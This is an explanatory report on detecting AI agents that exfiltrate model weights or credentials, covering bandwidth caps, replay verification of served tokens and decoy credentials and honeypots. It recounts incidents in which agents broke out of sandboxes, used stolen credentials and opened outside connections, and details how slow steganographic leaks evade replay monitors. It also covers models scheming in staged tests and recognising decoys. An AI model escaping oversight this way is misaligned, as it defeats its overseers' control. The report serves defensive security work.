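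Extra time helps only if somebody might notice the theft. Brown and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the chance of detection is the same each day. If that chance were 2 percent a day, staff would have an 85 percent chance of catching a 93-day theft, but only 11 percent for a 5.8-day theft and about 2 percent for a 22-hour theft. So a tight cap with weak monitoring would do little against a thief who compresses the weights well.

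### Compressing legitimate traffic

A company cannot set its cap on outbound data below the amount it must send customers. Greenblatt proposed compressing the model's text before it leaves the protected machines and decompressing it outside. Text compresses much better than weights, so customers' answers would fit under a tighter cap.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how much text can be compressed, using the ratio of compressed size to original size. Gzip, a common compression program, has a ratio of about 0.33 on most text. A small language model can do better because it predicts likely next words, and predictable words need fewer bits. The machine that restores the text needs a copy of the same model.

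The accompanying blog post, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, converts the ratios into time. It assumes that a company sends out 1 terabyte of text a day and that its weights are also 1 terabyte. Then

days to steal the weights = size of weights ÷ (daily traffic × compression ratio).

Without compression, the worst case is one day. A small general model compressed real chatbot conversations to a ratio of 0.18, which the post rounds to five days. Versions tuned to particular subjects reached 0.09, or roughly ten days. When the large model first rewrote its answers to maths and coding problems more briefly, the ratio fell to about 0.03. The post gives this as 20 days, although the formula gives about 33. But customers would receive different text, which may matter to some of them.

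The most extreme method sends only ten bits. A small model attempts a problem, the large model answers ten yes-or-no questions about the attempt, and the small model tries again. According to the post, this would extend the worst case to 250 days if it worked every time, but it is not ready for use. On one set of school maths problems, the small model corrected 23 percent of its wrong answers to problems the large model had got right. When it answered the questions itself, it still corrected 19 percent, so most of the gain came from thinking again. The best result, 72 percent, came from only 12 problems.

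All the estimates in days depend on rough guesses about traffic. One reader of the post suggested 1 to 10 terabytes of text a day for each data centre, and 1 to 10 terabytes for the weights. Across those ranges, the worst case without compression runs from 2.4 hours to ten days. A good objection in the same discussion was that the one-day figure assumes a thief uses the entire connection while customers receive nothing, which somebody would surely notice. Using a tenth of the capacity would take ten times as long.

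A cap on outbound traffic has to leave room for busy hours, and a thief might use that spare capacity without slowing anyone's service. A limit on the daily total that still permits short bursts would reduce the problem. Images, audio and video also take far more data than text, so a company that sends them needs a much higher cap.

### Anthropic's cap since 2025

Anthropic introduced limits on outbound network traffic in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them "preliminary" and more experimental than the company's other new controls. The limits had already brought a modest benefit, because to set them, staff had to work out how data was leaving the internal systems, and this improved their ability to detect and respond to problems.

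Anthropic expected a larger benefit eventually, when the limits would be so low that even an attacker who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to steal weights before anyone noticed. This implies that the limits were not that low yet. Anthropic's shorter announcement adds that security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The longer report suggests that the company might one day have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside, and presents the limits as preparation for that.

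Later accounts are more cautious. The February 2026 risk report says only that the limits make large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable". Anthropic's April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview judged that any one attempt by the model to copy weights out was "somewhat unlikely to succeed". That judgement covered the company's weight security, sandboxes and monitors together, which Anthropic still rated as only weak protection against this route. According to rud.is, the August risk report again lists the bandwidth limits among ten controls, but blacks out caveats on six of the ten without indicating which six.

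Neither the May 2025 report nor the February 2026 report states the limit, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. Publishing the limit might help an attacker, but giving a range for the number of days a theft would take would reveal less and still let readers judge the claim. The February report also says its protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, defined as people who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process weights. An AI agent that helps run those systems would have much the same access.

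### Permitted services as ways out

With all these limits, any service an agent is allowed to use is a possible way out. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face got online through the package server. An allowlist with a single internal server on it may therefore give an agent access to everything that server can reach. OpenAI tightened the rules on requests to the package server in early July, but this did not keep agents offline for long.

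In another case, on May 26, the agents already had permission to browse the web through a cache, a server that fetches pages under central rules. OpenAI had provided this access for some research workloads. Agents found other people's Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and used them, through the cache, to publish material on the site and set up a relay to other sites. The allowlist could only filter by destination, and an AI researcher's agent might visit Hugging Face every day. A rule that allowed reading but not writing would have been safer, if the cache could reliably distinguish the two.

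Outbound controls also reveal little about what happens inside the network. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on an internal server, so those messages did not have to leave the network. Companies can also limit and monitor traffic between their own clusters, and Anthropic says it does.

Sometimes the barrier is missing, as in the tests that led to Anthropic's own incidents, where a configuration error had left the internet connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment as its only layer of protection. The company now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed, and to permit only a connection to the model itself. Its February report on Opus 4.6 describes a similar check for new infrastructure code, in which automatic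 tests confirm that machines that should not communicate cannot do so. Such tests take little effort, and they find faults that might show up in a traffic log only after an agent has used them.

### OpenAI's restrictions after the incident

OpenAI's first response, on July 20, was to block all outbound access from the research workloads that ran agents' code and cut them off from the package server. It later removed that server from the environment.

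OpenAI's report of August 26 sets out a longer-term plan, parts of which were still under way. The company is restricting outbound access across its research clusters to a tightly controlled set of destinations. High-risk work may not reach the internet directly or through another service. It may use only a cached web service, and only when a specific task needs it. OpenAI decides case by case whether other research may use the same service, including to fetch live pages.

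Separate controls at the sandbox and the cluster are meant to enforce these limits, so that an agent that defeats one set still faces the other. OpenAI is also trying to prevent workloads from changing their own network boundaries, in response to an incident on July 19 in which agents used stolen credentials to create new internet-facing connections in its cloud. Those connections may have exposed some internal systems.

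OpenAI plans several independent alarms to detect attempts to get around the restrictions. It will also monitor the connections it still permits for intrusions, signs of data theft and unusual traffic volumes. It gives no detection rates or false-alarm rates for any of these measures.

The plan addresses the right problem because it treats routes through other services as seriously as direct ones. But the cached web service is still permitted and could have flaws of its own. Two layers are also less independent than they look if the same administrator account can change both. OpenAI says it regularly uses its own models to test the barriers, which should help find such connections before an agent does.

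### What the limits cost researchers

Research agents need outside material for ordinary work. OpenAI explains that its earlier rules were a compromise between security and usefulness, because some workloads needed packages or web pages. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after its incidents and briefly paused internal ones. It also stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some of that work had not resumed by the end of August. Anthropic was also adding monitors and stronger sandboxes during these pauses, so network limits alone would disrupt research less than the pauses did.

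Blocking access can also provoke the behaviour it is meant to contain. On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task: completing a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which the agent could not reach. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried, without success, to get online through the package server. Anthropic warns that agents often look for other routes when they cannot complete a task, and asks testers to confirm beforehand that each task has a solution. This takes researchers' time, but it should reduce the number of alarms caused only by missing files.

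For tests and training tasks, staff can often load the necessary packages and pages into a cache in advance. This is harder for an agent doing open-ended research, because its needs may not be clear until it starts. Case-by-case approval is reasonable for such work if it is quick. If it is slow, researchers may ask for broad exceptions and keep them. An exception that names the agent, the destinations and an end date would be easier to monitor than a broad one.

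A bandwidth cap should burden research less than an allowlist would. The compression post includes an informal estimate, based on about 20 people working on AI safety, that a team's use of models produces about 5 gigabytes of output a week. A cap of 1 megabit a second would allow about 76 gigabytes a week. The main difficulty is large legitimate transfers, such as moving new weights to the servers that will run them. These need a separate route with its own approval. Anthropic already requires a second employee to approve access to weights, and the same rule could apply to moving them.

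## Can model weights leaving inside ordinary answers be detected?

A company can block or cap most outbound connections, but a server that runs a model has to send answers to customers. A thief (human or AI) who controlled that server could hide data in the wording of those answers. Each answer would read normally and go to an approved destination, so neither an allowlist nor a traffic log would reveal the theft.

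The company can respond by running the model again on a trusted machine. If the original server behaved properly, the second run should choose nearly the same words. This method, called replay verification, has worked well in tests against thieves who try to move data quickly, but it works much less well against those who move it slowly.

### Replaying an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary, and the server then picks one at random, favoring tokens with higher scores. This randomness helps a thief hide data in an answer, because an unusual word could be the result of chance. But a computer usually derives its random numbers from a seed, a starting number that determines all the later ones. Anyone who knows the seed can therefore calculate what the random choices should have been.

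In November 2025 Roy Rinberg, who later led the study of text compression, and four colleagues proposed a way to use this against theft. The company fixes the seed in advance. A tamper-proof log records the prompt, the seed and the answer that the customer received. A separate, trusted machine then picks some of the logged answers at random. For each one, it feeds the prompt and the answer into its own copy of the model, which gives the scores at every position in a single pass. It then uses the seed to recreate the random numbers. In a common method of choosing tokens,

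prescribed token = the token with the highest (score ÷ temperature + random number),

where temperature is a setting that controls how much chance matters. Finally, the machine compares each prescribed token with the one the server sent.

The trusted machine reads the served answer instead of writing its own because a single different word would make the two texts diverge, and later comparisons would be meaningless. Reading is also often three to five times as fast as writing, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a companion study with several of the same authors.

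### Why honest servers also produce mismatches

Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A machine that rounded every result to a whole number would get 100 when it added 0.4 to 100, and 100 again when it added another 0.4. If it added the two small numbers first, it would round 0.8 to 1 and get a total of 101. AI chips round much more finely, but they add up very long lists of numbers in pieces. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling at once.

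These rounding differences seldom change which token wins, because the top token is usually well ahead, but they can when two tokens are almost tied. If the top two totals are 5.001 and 5.000, a rounding difference of 0.002 could reverse them, and an honest server would send a different token from the one the trusted machine computed. If the totals were 7 and 5, rounding would be an unlikely explanation for a mismatch. A mismatch is therefore more suspicious when the gap is wide.

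Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and that the rest usually had only two or three candidates. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed honest answers from four open models and found mismatches in 0.4 to 1.75 percent of tokens. Because an answer contains hundreds of tokens, 41 to 87 percent of answers had at least one mismatch, which would make an alarm for any mismatch useless. The size of the gap between candidates was informative, though, because 10 to 40 percent of the closest ties produced a mismatch, compared with fewer than 0.1 percent of the widest gaps.

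The trusted machine should also resemble the server. Karvonen and colleagues tested replay on faulty servers, such as ones running a model at lower precision than advertised. With one model, normal differences between two types of Nvidia chip hid the smallest faults, but using the same setup on both machines made those faults detectable. Even then, detection required evidence from a few thousand tokens. Companies also have an everyday reason to run such checks. Karvonen and colleagues note that a fault in Anthropic's service degraded answers for weeks without being noticed.

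### How much data could still get out

Rinberg and colleagues limited how much data a thief could hide in a model's answers by counting how many tokens the trusted machine would have accepted at each position. If it would accept only one, the thief can send nothing at that position. If it would accept two, the thief can send at most one bit, and in general the limit is the base-2 logarithm of the number of acceptable tokens. Adding up these limits gives a ceiling that holds for any method of hiding data.

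The test used 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For a model with 30 billion weights, less than 0.5 percent of the channel remained usable, which would make a theft take more than 200 times as long. In the compression example, with a terabyte of weights and a terabyte of text a day, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of one.

The factor of 200 somewhat overstates the benefit, because the baseline is a thief who can send any token at all. That would produce gibberish, which a much simpler filter could catch. A thief who already had to write readable text would be slowed by a smaller factor. On the other hand, the ceiling assumes that an outside accomplice knows the seed and the model's exact probabilities, so a real theft would probably be slower than the ceiling. The amount that can leave each day is a better measure of the risk than the slowdown.

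That amount depends heavily on traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) takes the remaining capacity as about 0.1 bits per token and applies it to a cluster of 200,000 chips, each writing 2,000 tokens a second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second.

At that rate, a terabyte could leave in under three days in the worst case, where the cluster is fully busy and the thief controls all its output. The estimate is consistent with the 200-day figure because such a cluster would write about 35 trillion tokens a day, or well over 100 terabytes of text. Compressing the weights by a factor of 16, which Brown and colleagues consider possible, would cut the 200 days to about 12.

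Rinberg and colleagues report a false-alarm rate below 0.01 percent. Their method sorts tokens into safe, suspicious and dangerous, and this rate covers only honest tokens labeled dangerous. In the chart behind the main result, the method is allowed to label up to another 0.5 percent of tokens suspicious. Both rates are per token. At one dangerous label in 10,000 tokens, about 5 percent of honest 500-token answers would contain one. Rinberg and colleagues leave each company to decide how to combine the labels and when to act on them.

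### Adding up evidence across answers

A patient thief could alter so few words that no single answer stood out. The company would need to combine evidence from many answers, but if it keeps checking the combined evidence, a run of unaltered answers will eventually look suspicious by chance. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues designed a monitor whose chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs.

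The monitor keeps a running total of the evidence, which starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the total by

1 + λ(A − q).

Here A is 1 if the answer is suspicious, meaning it has a mismatch with a gap above a chosen size, and 0 if it is clean. The number q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers are suspicious, and λ determines how much the next answer counts. The monitor sets λ using only earlier answers, and keeps it at zero unless the rate of suspicious answers has been above q. It caps λ at 0.5 ÷ q, so a clean answer can at most halve the evidence.

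Suppose that q is 0.02, so the largest permitted λ is 25. At that setting, a suspicious answer multiplies the evidence by 1 + 25 × 0.98 = 25.5, and a clean one multiplies it by 1 − 25 × 0.02 = 0.5. If 2 percent of honest answers are suspicious, the average multiplier is

0.02 × 25.5 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 1,

so honest traffic does not increase the evidence on average. Two suspicious answers in a row would raise it from 1 to 650. With two clean answers between them, it would reach only about 163.

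The alarm threshold is 200. A gambler who starts with one dollar and plays fair games without borrowing has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 dollars, because otherwise the gambler would come out ahead on average. The same reasoning limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.5 percent. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5 percent for the possibility that they set q too low, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent. The power monitors' false-alarm rates, by contrast, apply to each recording or each day, so their false alarms accumulate.

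The monitor keeps seven totals, each with a different minimum gap for a suspicious mismatch, and raises the alarm when their average reaches 200. This avoids guessing whether a thief will cause many narrow mismatches or a few wide ones. One small drawback is that a single total would have to reach 1,400 to trigger the alarm alone.

A larger set of honest answers would probably make the monitor more sensitive. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues estimated q from only 125 answers for each model. With that number, their formula gives a q of about 5.6 percent even if no answer is suspicious. Lowering q to the 2 percent in the example would take about 360 answers, with none suspicious.

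### What the monitor caught

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested two kinds of attack. In the weaker one, the thief does not know the seed and so cannot tell which token the trusted machine would produce. In the stronger one, the thief knows the seed and can make the mismatches look more like those that occur in normal operation. They ran the stronger attack at three speeds, and the fastest carried 0.03 to 0.05 bits per token, depending on the model.

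| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Weaker attack: median answers before the alarm | Stronger attack: runs caught within 250 answers (slow, medium, fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0%, 45.9%, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 5.6%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0%, 0%, 1.7% |

The monitor caught the weaker attack in all 1,000 runs for every model and never raised a false alarm. But the runs were not independent, because they all drew on the same 250 test answers for each model and setting.

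The stronger attack mostly escaped detection on the two models with the most honest mismatches. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. A small rounding difference might send a token to a different part, which would make the difference much larger. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis because they tested only four models. If it is right, AI companies would find this attack harder to detect, because most frontier models have this design.

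At the fastest rate that escaped detection on Qwen3-30B-A3B, stealing a terabyte from a company that sends out a terabyte of text a day would take nearly three years. Stealing it from the fully busy 200,000-chip cluster would take about eight days. A company could check far more than 250 answers in either period, but extra checks help only if the theft makes suspicious answers more common than q, and a careful thief might keep them below that level.

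Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also turned the earlier labels into a running alarm that sounds at the first dangerous token, a use Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed. The alarm missed the weaker attack in every run and sounded falsely in every honest run. It missed the attack because the attack used plausible words, and the earlier method labels a token dangerous only if it is implausible even before the random draw. It sounded falsely because honest traffic occasionally contains such tokens. The 250 honest answers from each model had at least 52,000 tokens, so even one false label in 10,000 would produce about five and make a false alarm almost certain.

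The new monitor's 1 percent limit holds only if the honest answers used to set q come from the same model, software and chips as live traffic, and from a similar mix of prompts. If customers start asking for different things, or an accomplice chooses the prompts, mismatches in honest answers may become more common and the limit no longer applies. The server must also not be leaking weights while the company collects these answers, because a leak already under way would raise q and escape detection, just as training in Kimpson's reference recordings hid later training from the power monitor.

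The test conditions also made detection easier than it would be on a busy service. The server and the trusted machine handled one request at a time, whereas a commercial server processes many at once in batches of varying size, which is a major cause of harmless mismatches. Prompts and answers were at most 512 tokens long, much shorter than an agent's typical work. However, the tests helped the thief in one way, by giving the accomplice the model's token probabilities along with each answer. Anthropic's interface, for example, does not supply them, and without them a thief would probably have to send data more slowly.

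### Removing the noise

If honest replays matched the original outputs exactly, a thief could no longer explain a mismatch as a rounding difference. Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that most of the apparent randomness comes from missing information about the original run. In tests of widely used software on Nvidia chips, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when they used the same type of chip, model, software, division of work among chips and number of requests processed together. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software added partial results in whatever order they arrived.

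Only the number of requests normally changes while a server is running, so the company would have to record one extra number at each step. The check then becomes a simple pass or fail, and it does not need the same chips. A simulator on ordinary processors reproduced all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared in one part of a small model. The simulator does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, although repeated runs of several such models on real chips matched.

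The alternative is software whose results don't depend on how many requests arrive together. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the first version from Thinking Machines Lab cut the text a server could produce by about 61.5 percent, and later engineering reduced the loss to about 34 percent. Cankaya puts the loss from Thinking Machines Lab's method at about 20 percent, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek's claim that its own version reduces output very little. These figures probably reflect different setups. *Vosti* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer related modes for commercial services, so exact replay looks increasingly practical.

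The company must still choose which answers to replay. If a share p of answers contains hidden data and the trusted machine checks k of them at random, the chance of picking at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With exact replay, checking one answer that carries stolen weights is enough to detect the theft. If the thief hides weights in one answer in 1,000, then 3,200 random checks give a 96 percent chance of catching it, whatever the total traffic. If the thief uses one answer in a million, the chance is only 0.3 percent.

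Replaying everything would close this gap but use a lot of chip time. Cankaya cites an average request of about 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 answer tokens. If chips read tokens three to five times as fast as they write them, replaying such a request would take roughly 70 to 85 percent as much chip time as serving it did, ignoring any savings from reusing earlier work.

### Small secrets and faithful answers

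Replay, like a bandwidth cap, does little to protect small secrets. In the tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the weaker attack could have sent up to about 470 bits before the typical alarm, and the fastest stronger attack about 2,100 bits without any alarm. A standard encryption key has 256 bits. Such a key could be worth as much as the weights because, as Rinberg and colleagues point out, a thief who had already copied an encrypted backup of a model would need only the key to open it.

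As with a computing ledger, the thief must not control the log or the trusted machine. The log must record what the server actually sent, and nobody with access to the server may know which answers the trusted machine will check. Ideally, the seed would also be hidden from the server, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues doubt it would stay secret once a thief controlled the whole server, so they tested the stronger attack. Replay also checks only the words, so it would not detect a signal in the timing of the answers.

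A matching replay shows that the server ran the right model faithfully, but not that the answer should have been released. If a model's intended output reveals its own weights, the trusted copy will produce the same text and every token will match. A model cannot normally read its weights while it answers a question, but an agent with access to the weight files could load part of them into its prompt and write them out without tampering with the server. The company would have to examine the content of answers to catch this, or prevent it by keeping the files where its agents cannot read them.

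## Do decoy credentials and servers catch AI agents, including ones that suspect a trap?

Traffic limits and compute ledgers are poor at catching password theft, because a password is small enough to pass under any bandwidth cap and an agent that uses it on somebody else's machines uses none of its own company's chip time. Decoys can do better because an action triggers them, however little data or computing it takes. A decoy credential is a password or key with no legitimate use, planted so that any use of it raises an alarm. A honeypot is a decoy server or service that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact.

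In tests, AI agents have often targeted decoys, sometimes just after writing that they suspected a trap. But most of these agents were told to attack a test network and had nothing to lose if somebody noticed. An agent hiding from the company that runs it would have more reason to be cautious.

### How a decoy raises an alarm

A decoy key can be a real key that gives no access to data or computing time. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, hrbrmstr (2026) describes leaving such keys on public servers. They belong to a real Amazon cloud account, but a policy blocks their use. When a thief tries one, Amazon records the refused request and a monitoring service turns the record into an alert. A thief who only asks Amazon whose key it is gets a normal answer, so the key looks valid.

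If every machine holds a different decoy key, the alert also shows where the thief found it. Cox (2026), writing for Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, applies this idea in *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach*. A separate key in each container (an isolated environment for one program) would show which container an agent had broken into. A key that only an administrator can read would show that the agent had gained administrator powers, and a reference to a decoy service on the public internet could show that it had left its sandbox. Cox matches such decoys to eleven steps of that breach and thinks the agents would have struggled to avoid them all, while admitting that a vendor "would think that". The argument is plausible because the agents did collect hundreds of real secrets and use some of them, but it relies on a reconstruction of the breach rather than a test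 of the decoys.

Honeypots vary in how much of a real system they imitate. According to *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, the simplest ones are safe and take little work to run but are unlikely to convince a skilled person. A complete machine is more convincing, but it takes more work to run and carries more risk if an intruder takes it over. A simple honeypot may be enough if its only purpose is to raise an alarm, because an intruder can set it off just by connecting. Stoll's fake memos had to be convincing enough to keep the intruder reading while technicians traced the line.

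An alarm from a decoy is strong evidence because honest work should almost never cause one. No approved job needs a decoy key, whereas a power detector has to separate unapproved training from similar-looking approved training. But *Honeypots for AI Agents*, an essay by a network security engineer, points out that a colleague on a shared machine may find the key and try it for a real task. A company's own security scanner may also connect to every server, including the honeypots. Staff would have to exempt the scanner, and an agent that gained control of it could then connect to the honeypots without setting off an alarm.

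An untouched decoy is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong than a triggered decoy is of a problem. Decoys cover only the places where someone planted them, and an agent that already knows which password it wants may never encounter one.

### Reading a decoy and using it

Agents often read more than they need. An agent repairing a program may open every file in the folder, including one with a decoy key, just to be thorough. *Honeypots for AI Agents* recommends treating any access to a decoy as a signal, but warns that well-behaved agents may collect credential files incidentally because they run with all of a developer's permissions. An alarm that goes off whenever a decoy is read would therefore flag many agents that have done nothing wrong.

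An honest agent seldom has reason to use the key after opening the decoy file. Suppose that honest agents open the file in one task out of 20 and use the key in one out of 10,000, while a misbehaving agent always opens the file and uses the key half the time. A misbehaving agent is then 20 times as likely as an honest one to open the file and 5,000 times as likely to use the key. These rates are invented, but a company could estimate the rates for honest agents by planting decoys and watching a few weeks of ordinary work.

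Most decoy keys raise an alarm only when they are used, because the alarm comes from the service that receives the key. The essay also describes Snare, a decoy tool for AI agents that raises an alarm when a program on the agent's machine loads the key, before any request goes out. This avoids a minutes-long delay in Amazon's logs. Loading a key is slightly weaker evidence than using it, though, because some programs load whatever key they find in the usual place.

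Where staff plant the decoy also matters. Reading a decoy file in the project folder is weak evidence of misconduct, but reading one that only an administrator can open, on a machine unrelated to the task, is already suspicious.

Even using a decoy does not prove bad intent. If a user asks an agent to check which leaked passwords still work, trying the decoy is part of the job. An agent whose own login has failed may try any key it finds, exceeding its permission without hiding it. Hidden instructions on a web page can also send an honest agent looking for passwords. The alarm is correct in the last two cases, but staff would need the agent's task and transcript to find out what went wrong.

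### Staged temptations

AI researchers also use "honeypot" to mean a test that gives a model an opportunity to misbehave. *AutoHoney* (2026) describes a system that plants these opportunities in four real codebases, such as a chance to sabotage an oversight tool while tidying up code. The researchers first gave the models goals that conflicted with their assigned work, through instructions or planted documents. Having a conflicting goal affected scheming more than what the goal was, and even the goal of promoting mechanical pencils produced substantial scheming.

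A test like this measures what a model tends to do in conditions that researchers have arranged, while a live decoy detects a particular agent's action, whatever the reason for it. The rate at which models act on staged temptations is therefore not a detection rate for live decoys, but it may help a company decide which models to watch most closely.

Models that recognised the test usually schemed less, though some took the bait anyway. This caution makes a test less reliable, because the model may behave worse when it thinks nobody is watching. In a live system it could be useful, because an agent that avoids every stray password in case it is a decoy also avoids the real ones.

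### What decoys have caught

In 2024, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, began using a public honeypot to look for AI attackers. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes a decoy server at ten internet addresses in various countries, which contained hidden instructions addressed to language models. Ordinary attack scripts cannot follow such instructions, and people take several seconds to answer them, so an intruder that obeyed within about 1.7 seconds was probably an AI agent.

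In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible AI agents, or about one in a million. At least one of the eight may have been a person, because its pauses between commands often exceeded ten seconds. The honeypot would also have missed any agent that ignored the instructions. The figure is now mainly of historical interest because agents and their use have changed so much.

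The method also works less well on newer models. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, tried hidden instructions on five newer models that were attacking a test server, and none of the 30 runs produced the model's true name. When they instead made naming the model a normal requirement of the decoy service, the agents gave their true names in 14 of 15 runs. In a larger test with 15 models, two decoys of this kind identified the right model in 90 to 92 percent of runs, partly by comparing writing styles. This kind of evidence could have helped Hugging Face in July, when it knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose model was responsible.

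A case reported by hrbrmstr shows how quickly a decoy key can work. Between August 29 and September 3, 2026, thieves took 52 or 53 sets of decoy keys (the post gives both numbers) from a small group of honeypots. A machine in Tokyo took 17 of them and within ten seconds tried to use them to run Amazon's cheapest AI model. Amazon refused all 19 requests. On September 3, a machine in Belgium also used a stolen key within ten seconds. The honeypots' logs did not show that machine, so the key revealed a theft that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

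Amazon's billing alerts, by comparison, usually arrive 8 to 12 hours apart. But the decoy raised the alarm quickly because the thief used the key quickly. If an agent kept a stolen key for a month before using it, the alarm would come a month later. The thief also ran a script, and nothing shows that an AI agent was choosing the targets.

Companies that sell decoys have tested them on AI agents. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) reports that agents using a range of open and frontier models set off its new decoy "100% of the time" on the company's own test networks. The decoy is a web service that offers to help visiting agents with their goals. Thinkst had not yet published the number of runs or the design of the test networks, and it does not mention any agents that were trying to avoid decoys. The result is useful evidence that unsuspecting agents will interact with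 an unfamiliar service that offers help, but catching agents that suspect a trap is harder.

Decoys did not reveal any of the incidents at Alibaba, OpenAI or Anthropic, so there is no comparable record of them catching a company's own agents.

### What AI companies have said about decoys

According to Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), OpenAI recommends deception against offensive agents, Anthropic uses honeypots in its security programme, and Google DeepMind proposes them for detecting misaligned agents. Judging by the evidence behind these claims, the approach is less settled than they make it sound.

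OpenAI recommended decoys in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, in August 2026. SC Media (2026) names the speakers as Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton of OpenAI. Cox quotes them as saying that decoys make an agent unsure whether a password will work or trigger an investigation, and that "Uncertainty ultimately slows down an attacker." CounterCraft, another decoy vendor, records the same advice and stresses that OpenAI recommended decoys as a way to make attacks harder, not as another source of alarms. The talk therefore better supports using decoys to hinder agents than to detect them.

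The Google DeepMind roadmap by Phuong and colleagues is more cautious than Tracebit's summary. It says honeypots may be less useful against AI insiders or may need adapting. The two are compatible, because an adapted honeypot may still be worth having. Tracebit's claim about Anthropic has the least support, because Tracebit quotes no Anthropic document and doesn't say where the honeypots are or whether they have caught an AI agent.

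SANS, a security training organisation, reports that guidance issued after the Hugging Face incident goes further than OpenAI's talk. The guidance recommends decoys both to slow agents down and to detect them, on the grounds that agents cannot easily tell real credentials from traps. Several studies in 2026 tested that claim.

### Can models recognise a decoy?

AI agents can recognize decoys if they are told what to look for. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) had three openly available models attack a test network with various combinations of real and decoy services. Some runs included an explanation of the known signs of common honeypots. The explanation raised the number of decoy services the models identified from 189 of 1,008 (19 percent) to 979 (97 percent). It also reduced the number of times they mistook the one real service for a decoy, from 7 of 142 cases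 to 1.

The signs appeared at almost the same rate in both sets of runs, but the models seldom interpreted them correctly without the explanation. A model could learn the same information in training, which would make popular honeypots less reliable. The three models had only 27 to 32 billion weights, and a frontier model may already have learned much of it. However, all the decoys in the study came from three free honeypot programs with well-known flaws, so the 97 percent figure may not apply to decoys that a company designs itself and keeps private.

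*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University, 2026) examines how an attacker with a limited budget might use suspicions that a machine is a honeypot. The test network had 20 machines, eight of them honeypots. Before the agent broke into a machine, its tools identified four of the eight honeypots and did not mistake any real machine for one. Once the agent was inside a machine, the tools identified every honeypot they examined.

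These figures reflect the detection tools more than the model, OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model from early 2025. The perfect score after entry also depended on the researchers having configured the real machines and the honeypots differently, and a defender could configure them alike. There were only eight honeypots, so recognising four before entry is consistent with a true rate of about 16 to 84 percent.

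When a honeypot is used as a tripwire, when an agent recognises it matters as much as how often, because an agent that has to break in to recognise it has already had its break-in recorded. With $5 to spend on its model, Xie's agent entered honeypots 58 percent of the time, the same rate as an agent choosing targets at random. The tools helped it leave sooner, which cut the amount it spent on each honeypot it entered by about 92 percent. The honeypots therefore wasted much less of the agent's money but could still have raised an alarm.

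Agents in both studies also had to contact a service before they could judge it. A honeypot that raises an alert on first contact would have caught them all, but contact is weak evidence for the same reason that reading a file is. OpenAI's staff, for example, saw a port sweep in June and let the run continue. A login attempt is stronger evidence, but an agent that recognises the honeypot first can avoid making one. This problem is worse for decoy keys, because an agent can study a key in a file without using it.

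### Agents that suspect a trap and go ahead

Agents that recognise a decoy can still be caught if they use it anyway, and *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai on research by Prinos, Brush and Denton, reports that they usually do. The researchers showed 21 models 174 pieces of information that an attacker might gather about a network, some of them containing bait, and the models marked what they would attack. Across 10,962 decisions, the models took the bait 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for 47 human security testers who had answered a similar questionnaire.

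Models that wrote that something looked like a trap still attacked it 73.4 percent of the time and avoided it 20 percent. Models that recognised more traps were not noticeably better at avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the trap in 98 percent of cases and attacked it in 73 percent, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned it in 10 percent and attacked it in 68 percent. Passwords and keys worked particularly well as bait, at 83 to 100 percent.

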